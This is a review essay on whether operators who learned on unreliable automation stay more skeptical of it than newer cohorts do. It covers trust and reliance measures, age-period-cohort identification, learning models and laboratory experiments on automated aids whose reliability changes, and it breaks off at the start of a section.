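# Cohort Effects in How Operators Calibrate Trust in Automated Systems

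## Trust, reliance and the meaning of a cohort effect

Automation has improved within the working lives of the people who operate it. Autopilots, alarms and diagnostic programs that once failed frequently now rarely fail, and staff who began with the old equipment work beside staff who have known only the new. Human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, have long asked how operators come to trust such systems and when they stop checking them. A narrower question is whether people who learned their work on unreliable automation stay more skeptical of it than people who first used it after it had improved. Such a lasting difference would be a cohort effect. It would matter for safety because the people most inclined to check a system might also be the closest to retirement.

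Two radiologists might read the same scan after the software has marked nothing on it. One, who learned on an early version that missed tumours and circled healthy tissue, goes over the image again by eye. Her colleague, who learned five years ago on its reliable successor, moves on to the next patient. The early failures may have made her more cautious, but she is also thirty years older than he is, has read far more scans, and is one of the few from her year who still read them. Any of these differences could explain why she checks again. Whether the second look is worth her time is a separate question, which depends on how often the current software misses something.

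### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most of this field uses the definitions in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as switching the system on, following its advice or leaving its output unchecked. Lee and See connect the two through a sequence taken from social psychology, in which beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

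Calibration is the match between trust and the system's capability, and the term is also used for the match between reliance and reliability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See add the term resolution for how much trust changes when capability changes. An operator whose trust hardly changes as a program improves from 70 to 95 percent accuracy has poor resolution. Part of the suspicion about veteran operators is that they have poor resolution, meaning that their trust has changed less than the equipment has.

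The usual terms for poor use of automation, misuse and disuse, come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. They illustrate disuse with a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

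Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, which become common when designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose the condition arises on one flight in 1,000, and a warning system catches it every time but also sounds on 5 percent of the safe flights. Over 1,000 flights, crews hear about 51 warnings, of which about 50 are false. A pilot who learns to discount that warning is judging it accurately, but the habit becomes a problem if it persists after engineers have fixed the system.

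Automation bias and complacency are both errors of trusting too much. Automation bias means following automated advice, or missing what the system fails to flag, when other available evidence shows that the system is wrong. Complacency means checking a system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. Infrequent checking alone does not establish complacency. Lee and See cite the psychologist Neville Moray's argument that operators who seldom look may be balancing the effort of looking against a small chance of failure. The younger radiologist is complacent only if the software misses enough tumours to justify a second look.

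### Why a trust rating and observed reliance can disagree

Most comparisons of older and newer operators use questionnaires, so it matters whether trust ratings predict behavior. Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to set it up, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects reliance. In one study they describe, errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where drivers were more confident in themselves, than in an unfamiliar one. A veteran operator who declines automated help may likewise be confident in her own skill rather than especially distrustful of the automation.

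People's trust ratings correlate only weakly with how much they use or follow automation. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between the two. The average was 0.15, which means that differences in trust accounted for about 2 percent of the differences in behaviour. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, though the highest came from an experiment with six participants and deserves little weight. Trust ratings were somewhat better at predicting where people looked. People who trusted the automation more monitored it less, with an average correlation of −0.31, but that average comes from two experiments with 35 and 6 participants.

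*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of the review, also covers experiments that varied the automation's reliability. As reliability increased, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as use. If the same holds outside the laboratory, decades of improvement in reliability could create a wide gap in trust ratings between people who responded to the improvement and people who did not, but a much smaller gap in how much they use automation.

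Trust and reliance are also only loosely linked among professional operators. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, put 17 US Army aviators through four simulator trials of about five minutes each, with automation available for all four of the tasks they had to manage at once. The aviators rated their general readiness to trust automation beforehand and their trust in this system after every trial. Neither rating predicted how long they kept the automation engaged. The kind of task did matter, and aviators under heavier workload more often accepted a prompt to hand a task over to the automation. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link between trust and reliance, but a strong one would probably have shown up.

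A person can also rely heavily on a system they trust little. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) thought AI systems were poor at mathematics and prone to making things up, but used them anyway because nothing else was available at two in the morning.

Observed reliance also has a weakness as a measure, since a high rate of agreement with a system may reflect good judgment or none. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice that tried to address this by establishing whether the advice was right in each case. Accepting wrong advice then counts as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so researchers have barely applied this better method to the experienced operators they need to study cohort effects. Questionnaires remain easy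 to use, and their scores do reflect real differences between systems. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item trust scale that tracked how trustworthy a system was and predicted people's intention to rely on it, but warns that a high or low score cannot by itself establish good judgment.

### Age, date and year of entry

The encyclopedia entry *Cohort Analysis* defines a cohort as people who went through the same significant event in the same interval. The event can be birth, which gives the generations people usually think of as cohorts, but it can also be starting work as a pilot or first using a kind of software.

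Bell (2020), in *Age period cohort analysis*, distinguishes three ways in which a population's attitudes can change. An age effect comes from growing older. A period effect comes from the date and affects everyone at once, as a notorious crash might lower trust in autopilots among pilots of every age. A cohort effect comes from spending one's formative years in a particular period, and it lasts afterwards. In a single survey, the date is the same for all respondents, so a respondent's age determines their cohort.

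In a hypothetical 2026 survey, operators rate their trust in automation from 0 to 100. Sixty-year-olds average 50 and 30-year-olds average 65, a gap of half a point per year of age. Everyone entered the occupation at 25, so the older group started in 1991 and the younger in 2021.

Ageing could explain the whole gap. If people lose half a point of trust each year, today's 30-year-olds will average 50 when they reach 60, and the equipment of 1991 need not have had any effect. Year of entry could explain the gap equally well. If operators start with half a point more trust for each later year of entry, and their trust then stays constant, today's 30-year-olds will still average 65 at the end of their careers.

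A gap could also arise because trusting operators left more often than skeptical ones, even if no individual changed and the two groups began alike. Suppose 80 people entered in 1991, of whom 50 rated their trust at 80 and 30 rated it at 40. Their average was 65, the same as among the recruits of 2021. Over the next 35 years, 40 of the trusting operators left, perhaps for management, and all the skeptics stayed. The remaining ten trusting operators and 30 skeptics average 50. Departures this lopsided are unlikely to explain the whole gap anywhere, but milder ones could explain part of it.

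Selective retention can also hide a cohort effect, if the people who came to distrust automation because of early systems are the ones who quit. Medical Xpress (2018) reported suggestive evidence from a study of Florida hospitals, in which doctors left when new record-keeping technology forced them to change their routines. The effect was stronger among older doctors and those whom earlier systems had already disrupted. Doctors who leave a hospital may still practice elsewhere, however, and Medical Economics (2026) reported a newer study in which health-record software was not among the main reasons physicians gave up clinical work. Neither study measured trust, so the size and even the direction of the bias are unknown for any given occupation.

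Following the same people over time helps less than one might expect. Suppose researchers return in 2036 and find that every operator has stayed, and that each gives the same rating as before. That looks like proof that the gap came from year of entry. Yet it fits just as well with a world in which ageing lowers trust by half a point a year while better equipment raises everyone's trust by half a point a year, so that the two cancel. Several mixtures fit too:

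| Account of the same data | Points per year of ageing | Points per calendar year | Points per later year of entry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Entry year alone | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Ageing, offset by better equipment | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| An even mixture | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The reason is arithmetical. Age equals the date minus the year of birth and, if everyone starts at 25, it also equals the date minus the year of entry, plus 25. If *a*, *p* and *c* are the effects of age, period and cohort, the 2026 survey fixes only *a* − *c*, at −0.5, and the return visit fixes only *a* + *p*, at zero. Adding any amount to both *a* and *c* and subtracting the same amount from *p* leaves both results unchanged. Bell calls the possible combinations a "line of solutions" and argues that no statistical technique can select one without an assumption from outside the data.

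Such an assumption can at least narrow the range. If better equipment never lowers trust, then *p* is zero or more, and in this example *c* can be at most 0.5. The cohort effect could still account for all of the gap or none of it. The cancelling account is plausible for automation, since the whole question starts from steadily improving equipment.

### The added difficulty with operators

An early entry year brings both long general experience and long experience with automation, and these need not affect trust in the same direction. An operator who started work in 1991, at a workplace that installed automation in 2001, has by 2026 worked for 35 years, 25 of them with automation. A colleague who started in 2021 has five years of each. Lee and See cite an experiment in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. Long use may therefore raise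 trust in people whose formative experience lowered it. Lee and See also report that low initial reliability can depress trust even after a system improves, which is one reason to take the idea of a cohort effect seriously.

Recruiting people who started at different ages would loosen the tie between age and experience, but experience would still be tied to entry year, because years in the job always equal the current year minus the year of entry. In *Army aviators' perceptions of advanced cockpit aircraft*, Feltman, Kelley and Curry (2018) found signs of distrust among more experienced aviators, a result equally consistent with a cohort effect and an effect of experience. Flight instructors interviewed by Bender and Hayden (2025) for *Investigating Young Pilots' Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation* indicated that trainees now use automation earlier than previous generations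 did. This is evidence that formative experience has changed, but all 11 interviewees were 27 or younger, so the study has no older group to show whether trust has changed too.

### Designs that could isolate a cohort effect

Nobody appears to have compared operators from different entry years at the same level of experience while holding the equipment constant. Several study designs would come closer to this comparison than a single survey would.

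**Repeated surveys** put the same questions to fresh samples every few years, so that analysts can track each entry cohort as it ages. The questions need to refer to a fixed system or scenario, since "the autopilot" in 1996 and "the autopilot" in 2026 are different machines. Analysts also need an estimate of who has left and an explicit assumption about age or period effects.

**Panels** follow the same individuals and handle departures better, because researchers can check whether the people who later left had answered differently from the start. A panel needs several entry cohorts, a decade or more of funding and continued contact with people after they quit. Even then, every point on the line of solutions fits the data equally well.

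Researchers could compare operators at equal tenure, such as five years in the job, who entered at different times. Those who entered in 1996 reached that point in 2001, and those who entered in 2021 reach it in 2026. The comparison would require an archived simulator test with the same failures, along with its results from 2001. It still could not separate the cohort effect from shifts in general attitudes between the two dates.

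A sudden change of equipment offers the best chance of separating formative experience from entry year, particularly where workplaces changed at different times. Suppose one hospital replaced an error-prone program in 2018 and another did so in 2022. Radiologists who joined the two hospitals in 2020, at the same age and with the same training, would have the same total experience in 2026, but only those at the second hospital would have spent their first two years with the error-prone program. Researchers could then use the error rate each recruit encountered in place of entry year. Bell discusses a general version of this approach, in which analysts directly measure the supposed cause of a cohort difference.

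A fair comparison would have to account for the two extra years that recruits at the first hospital had on the reliable program, either by matching the groups on time with it or by waiting until the difference became trivial. It would also require that the hospitals had not chosen their replacement dates because of how their staff felt about the software. Both groups would have to read the same cases on the same current system. Some cases would need errors planted in the output, so that researchers could count a second look as good calibration only where it was worth taking.

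## Why early failures might leave lasting skepticism, and why it might fade

Radiologists who spent their first two years with an error-prone program might still distrust its replacement a decade later, or they might lose that distrust within months. Which happens depends on how people learn from failure and whether they keep using a system after it fails. Psychologists, sociologists and economists have proposed several mechanisms, with different predictions about how long the skepticism will last and whom it will affect.

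### Counting successes and failures

The simplest account treats an operator as someone who keeps a tally. Suppose she starts with no idea how reliable a program is, so that every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely to her. Statisticians call this starting point a uniform prior. If she then sees *f* failures in *n* uses, the beta-binomial rule gives the failure rate she should expect:

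expected failure rate = (*f* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The added 1 and 2 come from the prior, which counts for as much as one imaginary failure and one imaginary success.

A veteran saw 20 failures in her first 100 uses of the program. Engineers then fixed it, and it now fails once in 1,000 uses. A newcomer starts on the day of the fix, and over the next 1,000 uses both see the same single failure. The veteran has seen 21 failures in 1,100 uses, so she expects a failure rate of 22/1,102, or about 2.0 percent. The newcomer expects 2/1,002, or about 0.2 percent. After 10,000 shared uses with 10 failures, the veteran's estimate falls to about 0.31 percent and the newcomer's to about 0.11 percent.

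Both applied the same rule correctly to what they saw. The veteran's estimate is too high because the rule assumes a constant failure rate, and the program's rate changed. The gap closes as her first 100 uses become a smaller share of the total, so it depends on the number of uses rather than the number of years. Someone who runs the program 20 times a working day reaches 10,000 uses in about two years, while someone who runs it twice a week needs almost ten years to reach 1,000. If people learn by counting, a cohort effect should be temporary and should last longest for equipment that operators seldom use.

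A veteran who knows about the fix has good reason to discount the failures she saw before it. She might count each early use as a tenth of a use, which leaves her with 2 failures in 10 uses. Or she and the newcomer might both forget gradually, so that the weight of any use halves over the next 1,000 uses. The table compares these possibilities, assuming that failures come at even intervals and that the prior keeps its full weight.

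| Treatment of old evidence | Veteran after 1,000 shared uses | Newcomer after 1,000 | Veteran after 10,000 | Newcomer after 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Every use counts equally | 2.0% | 0.20% | 0.31% | 0.11% |
| Uses before the fix count one tenth | 0.40% | 0.20% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Weight of any use halves every 1,000 uses | 1.5% | 0.24% | 0.17% | 0.17% |

With gradual forgetting, the veteran's first 100 uses eventually count for about a tenth of one use, and she becomes indistinguishable from the newcomer. But both also forget thousands of successes, so their estimates end up further from the true failure rate of 0.1 percent than those of a newcomer who remembers everything.

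### Avoiding the system

All of this assumes that the veteran keeps using the program. If she stops, her tally stays at 20 failures in 100 and she still expects a failure rate of about 21 percent, however good the program becomes.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. People repeat what has worked, so they collect little further evidence about anything that disappointed them early. They keep using a program that at first seems better than it is, and so discover their mistake, but they drop one that seems worse than it is and don't learn that they misjudged it.

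Suppose operators abandon any program that fails at least twice in their first ten uses. If the program fails 20 percent of the time, about 62 percent of new operators will abandon it. After engineers cut the failure rate to 5 percent, about 9 percent will. The earlier cohort then contains far more people who gave up, and none of them will find out that the program improved. A few people in the later cohort will be just as skeptical because they had bad luck.

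Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who use a disappointing option less without abandoning it. If the veteran in the counting example uses the repaired program a tenth as often as the newcomer, she will have 1,000 further uses when he has 10,000. She will then expect a failure rate of 2.0 percent, about 18 times his estimate of 0.11 percent.

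Denrell and March also find that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias, because people are less quick to drop an option after a bad start. However, slow learners also stay longer with bad options. An employer who tells staff to keep using an unreliable program may prevent some unjustified avoidance, but the staff will experience more failures.

Whether avoidance cuts off information depends on the equipment. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, built this into a mathematical model of an operator who can switch between automatic and manual control. At each step the operator has a belief about how capable the automation is. When she can observe its performance, her belief moves part of the way towards its true capability, and it moves further if the display is clear. When she cannot observe it, her belief drifts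 back towards whatever she believed at the start. Her trust follows her belief with a lag:

trust now = (1 − *s*) × previous trust + *s* × current belief + random variation

A small *s* means trust changes slowly. Self-confidence in manual control follows the same rule. The operator takes over when her trust falls more than a set amount below her self-confidence, and hands control back when it rises more than that amount above her self-confidence.

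Air traffic controllers can see how well a radar is working even if they do not accept its information, but an office worker has to use a photocopier's automatic sorter to learn whether it works. Gao and Lee simulated both kinds of automation, letting each develop faults and then recover. The simulated operators returned to the automation more slowly when they could judge it only by using it. Gao and Lee suggest that this might explain why trust recovered quickly in some earlier experiments but did not fully recover in others.

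The model also matched real behaviour well. In an experiment with 24 people who ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant over three days, it accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variation in reliance. Gao and Lee chose the model's settings partly by searching for a good fit to the same data, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The experiment was also very short compared with a career.

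In the model, an operator's opinion of the automation drifts back toward her first impression while she works manually. An operator who began with a high opinion and then ran into faults gradually recovers that opinion and may try the automation again, while one whose first impression was bad returns to it. This would produce a cohort effect even if both operators had seen the same number of failures. However, the experiment offers little support for this drift, since changing its strength improved the model's fit slightly in one condition and not at all in the other three.

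Avoidance could sustain skepticism for an entire career, but only where operators can choose whether to use the system. It should therefore matter more for an optional diagnostic program than for a cockpit alarm that sounds automatically, although a crew that ignores the alarm may never learn that it was right. If avoidance sustains skepticism, that skepticism should shrink once an employer makes the improved system compulsory. The other mechanisms don't imply this as clearly.

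### Giving failures extra weight

Early failures would influence trust for longer if each failure affected it more than a success did. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured how much trust people lose after a single failure. Their 75 participants studied a series of pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they tried to pick the picture they had seen from a pair. In each trial, participants made a first choice, received a recommendation from an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, and made a final choice. They then learned whether their final choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

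A wrong recommendation lowered trust by an average of 3.7 to 5.0 points, depending on the participant's own answers, and a right one raised it by 1.2 to 1.9 points. Among participants whose first choice was correct, bad advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong and by 3.7 if it was right. An early failure that harmed a patient might therefore lower trust more than an identical failure that somebody caught in time.

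At these rates, about three good recommendations make up for one bad one. If a program now fails once in 1,000 uses, an imbalance of this size could not keep trust low for long.

It is also unclear whether the participants gave failures too much weight. Someone who estimates an aid's reliability by counting its successes and failures, and who expects it to be right 80 percent of the time, should change her estimate four times as much after a failure as after a success, because a failure is further from what she expected. The larger drops that Yang and colleagues observed could come from this kind of counting.

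Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, provide a better test because they estimated separate weights for successes and failures. They gave 130 people a simulated drone surveillance task with an automated threat detector that was right 62 to 70 percent of the time. They fitted a version of the counting rule to each person's trust ratings over 100 trials. In the largest group, 91 people, a success had an average weight of 2.21 and a failure 1.88, so failures had no extra weight. But for 25 people, whom Chung and Yang call disbelievers, the weights were 0.43 and 6.48. The other 14 people's ratings varied too much for the model to fit closely.

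The disbelievers checked the detector's verdict against the images in 78 percent of trials, compared with 51 percent in the largest group. The extra checking did not make them significantly better at finding threats, and they did worse on a tracking task they performed at the same time.

If the veteran and the newcomer both had the disbelievers' average weights and the same uniform prior as before, then after 1,000 shared uses the veteran would expect a failure rate of about 23 percent and the newcomer 1.7 percent. After 10,000, the veteran would expect 4.3 percent and the newcomer 1.5 percent. The gap still closes, but much more slowly than with equal weights. The newcomer's estimate stays near 1.5 percent, about 15 times the true rate, however long he uses the program. Extra weight on failures would thus make some people in every cohort too pessimistic, and there would also be a cohort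 effect that slowly fades.

Some of this pessimism existed before the task. In the earlier survey, the disbelievers expected less benefit from automated systems than the others did and were less inclined to think that automation performs almost perfectly. Bad experiences earlier in life or temperament might explain this. Neither experiment compared cohorts, and participants in both used the automation for about half an hour or less, so the results cannot show whether the effect of a failure lasts for years. Experiments that vary when the failures occur test the effect of first impressions more directly.

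### Formative years and lifetime experience

Sociologists have an older reason to expect a lasting effect. Karl Mannheim argued in *The Problem of Generations* (1928) that early impressions settle into a natural view of the world, which people then use to interpret later events. The demographer Norman Ryder added in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965) that social change most affects young adults, who are old enough to take part in it but have not yet committed themselves to an occupation or a way of life.

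On this view, the veteran adds the 20 early failures to her tally and also learns from them what automation is like. She may take a later failure as confirmation and a long run of successes as luck. Her skepticism should last for her whole career and carry over to new equipment.

Economists have studied the best-measured case, which concerns the stock market. Malmendier and Nagel (2011), in *Depression Babies*, asked whether people who had lived through poor returns invested differently from people who had lived through good ones. They used US household surveys from 1960 to 2007. For each household they calculated a weighted average of stock returns over the lifetime of its head. For a person of age *A*, the return from *k* years ago has the weight

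*w*(*k*) = (*A* − *k*)^λ / [1^λ + 2^λ + … + (*A* − 1)^λ]

The denominator makes the weights add up to 1, and λ determines how they change with time. If λ is zero, every year since birth counts equally. A positive λ gives recent years more weight, and a negative λ gives early years more. Malmendier and Nagel estimated λ from the households' behaviour instead of choosing it in advance.

Malmendier (2021) reports in *Experience Effects in Finance* that people at the 90th percentile of the returns they had lived through were 10.2 percentage points more likely to own stocks than people at the 10th. On average, 34.2 percent of households owned stocks. People who had lived through low returns were also more pessimistic about future returns.

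The estimate of λ was about 1.3, so early experience received less weight than recent experience. This counts against a strong version of the formative-years theory, under which λ would be negative or the weights would peak in young adulthood. Malmendier reports that more flexible curves, including ones with humps, fitted no better, though she notes that long-term surveys of the same people might distinguish the curves better. Early experience still had some influence decades later, but the data show no sign of a period that outweighs the rest of life.

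Malmendier and Nagel's summary of their project shows how slowly an experience fades. The 2008 stock market return makes up 6.7 percent of the lifetime average of someone who was 30 in 2009. Its share falls to 3.8 percent when that person is 40 and to 1.7 percent at 60. These figures correspond to a λ of about 1, slightly below the later estimate.

The same formula can also weight years of work. Suppose an operator has worked with automation for 20 years and it was unreliable for the first five. With λ at 1.3, those five years get about 5 percent of the weight, compared with 25 percent under equal weighting. But if the automation failed 20 percent of the time in those years and 0.1 percent of the time afterwards, the operator's weighted average failure rate is still about 1.1 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for a newcomer. When current failures are very rare, frequent early failures can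 dominate what a person expects, even if they are heavily discounted.

Malmendier and Nagel could control for age and year at once because they measured the supposed cause of a cohort difference directly, an approach Bell discusses. That cause was the returns people had lived through, which differed between cohorts and also changed over time within each one.

The finding also implies that new events affect young people more, because each year makes up a larger share of their experience. Malmendier and Nagel calculated that the crash of 2008 should reduce stock ownership by about 6 percentage points among 30-year-olds and 3 points among 60-year-olds. A serious automation failure today might likewise reduce newcomers' trust more than veterans', narrowing the gap between them. *Investor experiences and financial market dynamics* (Malmendier, Pouzo and Vanasco, 2020) uses a theoretical model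 to show that cohorts become more alike when they weight recent events more heavily, because they are then all reacting to much the same recent past.

In the finance research, bad years for stocks made people avoid stocks but not bonds, and bad years for bonds did the reverse. If trust in automation works the same way, distrust of an old autopilot need not extend to a diagnostic program. It is harder to predict whether it would extend to the autopilot's replacement, because which experiences people group together is an open question, according to Malmendier.

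Expertise also did not remove the effect. Malmendier describes evidence that even the central bankers who set US interest rates tilt their inflation forecasts towards the inflation they have lived through. Veterans may therefore change their expectations less when they are told that a program's failure rate has fallen than when they use the program themselves.

The analogy with investors has limits. Investors who sold all their shares can still see from the news that the stock market has recovered, while an operator who has switched off a program may see nothing of its later performance. Lasting skepticism could therefore be more common among operators than among investors. But engineers can often point to a specific repair, which gives operators a reason to disregard old failures, and investors rarely have such a reason.

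### Skepticism learned from colleagues

A recruit who has never seen a failure can still be skeptical if the people who train him saw many. Gao and Lee suggest that an operator's initial bias may come partly from other people's impressions of automation. Suppose the newcomer in the counting example hears about the veteran's first 100 uses and gives them half the weight of his own, so he starts with a tally of 10 failures in 50 uses. After he uses the repaired program 1,000 times and sees one failure, he expects a failure rate of 1.1 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for a newcomer who had heard nothing.

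If, as Malmendier argues, people learn more from what they live through than from what they are told, recruits who only hear about early failures should be less skeptical than the operators who experienced them. But even a mild warning could have a lasting effect if it stops recruits from trying the system, because they would then gather no evidence against the warning.

Training can also pass on cautious behaviour without the attitude behind it. After a bad first year with a program, a hospital might require staff to confirm every result by hand, and the rule could remain after everyone who remembers the reason for it has left. A new employee who follows the rule would look skeptical in a record of her behaviour, even though she might rate her trust in the program as high.

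Cohort effects are harder to detect when veterans pass their doubts on to recruits. The two groups may then give similar trust ratings, and a researcher who compares them will find no cohort effect even though early failures made both groups wary. Comparing workplaces with different histories would be more informative. Recruits who are comfortable with the new equipment can also influence their older colleagues by showing them that it works. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins has found evidence that airline pilots share beliefs about automation, so both kinds of influence are plausible.

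### What each mechanism predicts

Several of these mechanisms could operate in the same person. A veteran might give failures extra weight, use the system less as a result, and then warn recruits about it. Researchers can best tell the mechanisms apart in situations where their predictions differ, such as a period of compulsory use or the arrival of a new system.

| Mechanism | How long the veterans' skepticism lasts | Newcomers who saw no early failures | When a new system replaces the old one |
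|---|---|---|---|
| Counting every use equally | Fades with use, slowly if use is rare | Soon trust a reliable system | Skepticism carries over if operators treat both as one system |
| Counting with old evidence discounted | Fades faster | Soon trust a reliable system | Skepticism fades quickly, especially if operators know what changed |
| Avoidance | Lasts while operators can avoid the system and cannot otherwise observe it | Mostly trust it, though an unlucky few give up | Skepticism fades if use is compulsory or performance is visible |
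| Extra weight on failures | Fades slowly | Some stay too pessimistic in every cohort | Skepticism carries over if operators treat both as one system |
| Formative years | Lasts for a career | Stay more trusting, even after later failures | Skepticism carries over |
| Lifetime experience, with recent years weighted more | Fades over decades | React more strongly than veterans to a new failure | Skepticism carries over only to systems that operators group with the old one |
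| Transmission | Can outlast the veterans themselves | Skeptical if skeptics trained them | Skepticism carries over if the training and rules stay the same |

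## Laboratory experiments that vary when automation fails

Experimenters can randomly assign some participants to see a system fail early. Age, temperament and years in the job then differ between groups only by chance, so a large and repeatable difference in later trust probably comes from what each group saw. This makes experiments the best available test of whether formative experience affects later trust. But they cannot establish a cohort effect, because the formative period lasts minutes or days and researchers don't follow up with participants years later.

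Psychologists call it primacy when early events influence a judgment more than later ones, and recency when later events have more influence. Strong recency would make any cohort effect short-lived, since veterans would soon judge a repaired system by its recent record.

### An aid that improves from guessing to perfection

Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada have run a series of experiments on automation that improves while people use it. In the earliest, *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked 98 people, most of them recruited through the university's psychology department, to play geologists testing soil. On each trial, an automated aid recommended "blue" or "orange". A picture of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 then appeared for 1.2 seconds, and the participant judged which colour was more common.

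Each participant did 300 trials in six blocks of 50. For 53 participants, the aid was right half the time in the first block, no better than chance, and improved by ten percentage points a block until it was perfect. For the other 45, it started perfect and got worse by the same steps. After every ten trials, participants rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The instructions warned that the aid's accuracy could vary from one soil site to the next, but participants never learned whether a particular answer had been right.

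Trust in the worsening aid fell, but only after a while. Trust in the improving aid also fell, and it did not recover even in the last block, when the aid made no mistakes. People who began with the perfect aid trusted it slightly more by the end of that first block. The effect of flawless performance therefore depended on what people had experienced before it.

The team's lab, the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, has suggested that participants quickly decided the aid was not worth considering, stopped checking it and so never noticed the improvement. This is a laboratory version of avoidance. But participants' accuracy rose as the aid improved, so they must have kept using at least some of its advice.

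The lack of feedback may matter more. Suppose a participant picks the right colour 70 percent of the time on her own. An aid that guesses would disagree with her on 50 percent of trials, and a perfect aid would disagree on 30 percent. If she blames the aid for every disagreement, the perfect aid will seem only 70 percent reliable. That would explain why trust recovered little, though not why it kept falling.

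The starting level may matter as well. Rittenberg's team gave 49 new participants an aid that began at 70 percent, reached 100 percent in the fourth block and stayed there. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues also found signs that trust tends to rise when accuracy is above about 70 percent and fall when it is below. However, Rittenberg's team recruited the 70 percent group separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to start at 50 or 70 percent. The new group also trusted its aid less in the first block than the 50 percent group had, even though its aid was better, so the two groups may have been different kinds of people.

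### Reliance can change while trust stays flat

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the experiment with a direct measure of reliance. Participants answered, saw the aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers counted how often participants switched when the aid disagreed. They recruited 139 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded those whose unaided answers were little better than guesses, which left 80, with 40 using each version of the aid.

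Trust did not differ between the two groups or change over the 300 trials. Reliance rose by about 2 percentage points per block with the improving aid and fell by about 3 with the worsening one. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant, but neither trend was significant alone.

Even this modest adjustment might not mean that participants noticed the aid changing. A participant who is right 70 percent of the time, for example, is wrong in 30 percent of her disagreements with an aid that guesses and in all of her disagreements with a perfect one. If she feels less sure when she is wrong, she might switch to the aid's answer in 40 percent of those cases but only 30 percent of the cases where she is right. Her measured reliance would then rise from 33 to 40 percent as the aid improves, even though she follows the same policy throughout. Holland and colleagues doubt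 that participants could judge their own performance, which would weaken this explanation, but their measure cannot rule it out.

Final accuracy is an even weaker guide to reliance. If the same participant switches to the aid's answer in 35 percent of disagreements, whichever aid she has, her final accuracy will rise from 63 percent with the guessing aid to about 80 percent with the perfect one. Her accuracy can therefore improve without any increase in her reliance on the aid, although the improvement does show that she used its advice.

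*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) again used 80 online workers and the same changes in reliability, but participants were told the right answer after every trial. Those who started with a 100% reliable aid trusted it more throughout the experiment than those who started with a 50% reliable one, which was no better than guessing. Yet trust in both groups stayed level as the aids changed, even though the two groups' reliability levels had reversed by the end.

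Taken at face value, this is the clearest case of primacy in the series, but it has two weaknesses. The test for the difference in trust used 452 degrees of freedom, a number that should reflect how many independent observations there are, although only 80 people took part. It seems to have treated repeated ratings from one person almost as if they came from different people, which overstates the certainty of the result. The researchers also took no trust rating before the first trial, so a gap between the groups that stays constant whatever the aid does could come from the first block or from chance having put more trusting people in one group.

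| Experiment | Feedback | When people saw the advice | Trust as the aid went from 50% to 100% | Difference in trust between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | None | Before answering | Fell | Higher at first with the reliable start |
| Holland and colleagues | None | After a first answer | Flat | None |
| Holland and Neyedli | After every trial | Before a final answer | Flat | Higher throughout with the reliable start |

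The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference produced which result. Holland and colleagues suspect that giving an answer first changes how people see the advice, perhaps because they compare it with their own choice. Feedback may have steadied trust in the 2025 experiment, but trust was also steady without it in the previous experiment. The move from students to paid online workers could also have affected the results, and groups of about 40 are small enough for modest effects to appear or disappear by chance.

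People may also have trouble noticing gradual change. An increase from 80 to 90 percent reliability means only five more correct recommendations in a block of 50. In a virtual-reality experiment reported in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), people's observations of such changes differed from what the underlying probabilities predicted.

In all three experiments, final accuracy rose as the aid improved from guessing to perfect performance, but trust did not. If operators behave the same way, a veteran could still report low trust after any difference in how she works has disappeared.

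### The same errors in a different order

When reliability changes gradually, both groups have seen the same total number of errors by the end, but at any given moment their aids differ greatly in reliability. A simpler design places a fixed set of errors at the start or the end.

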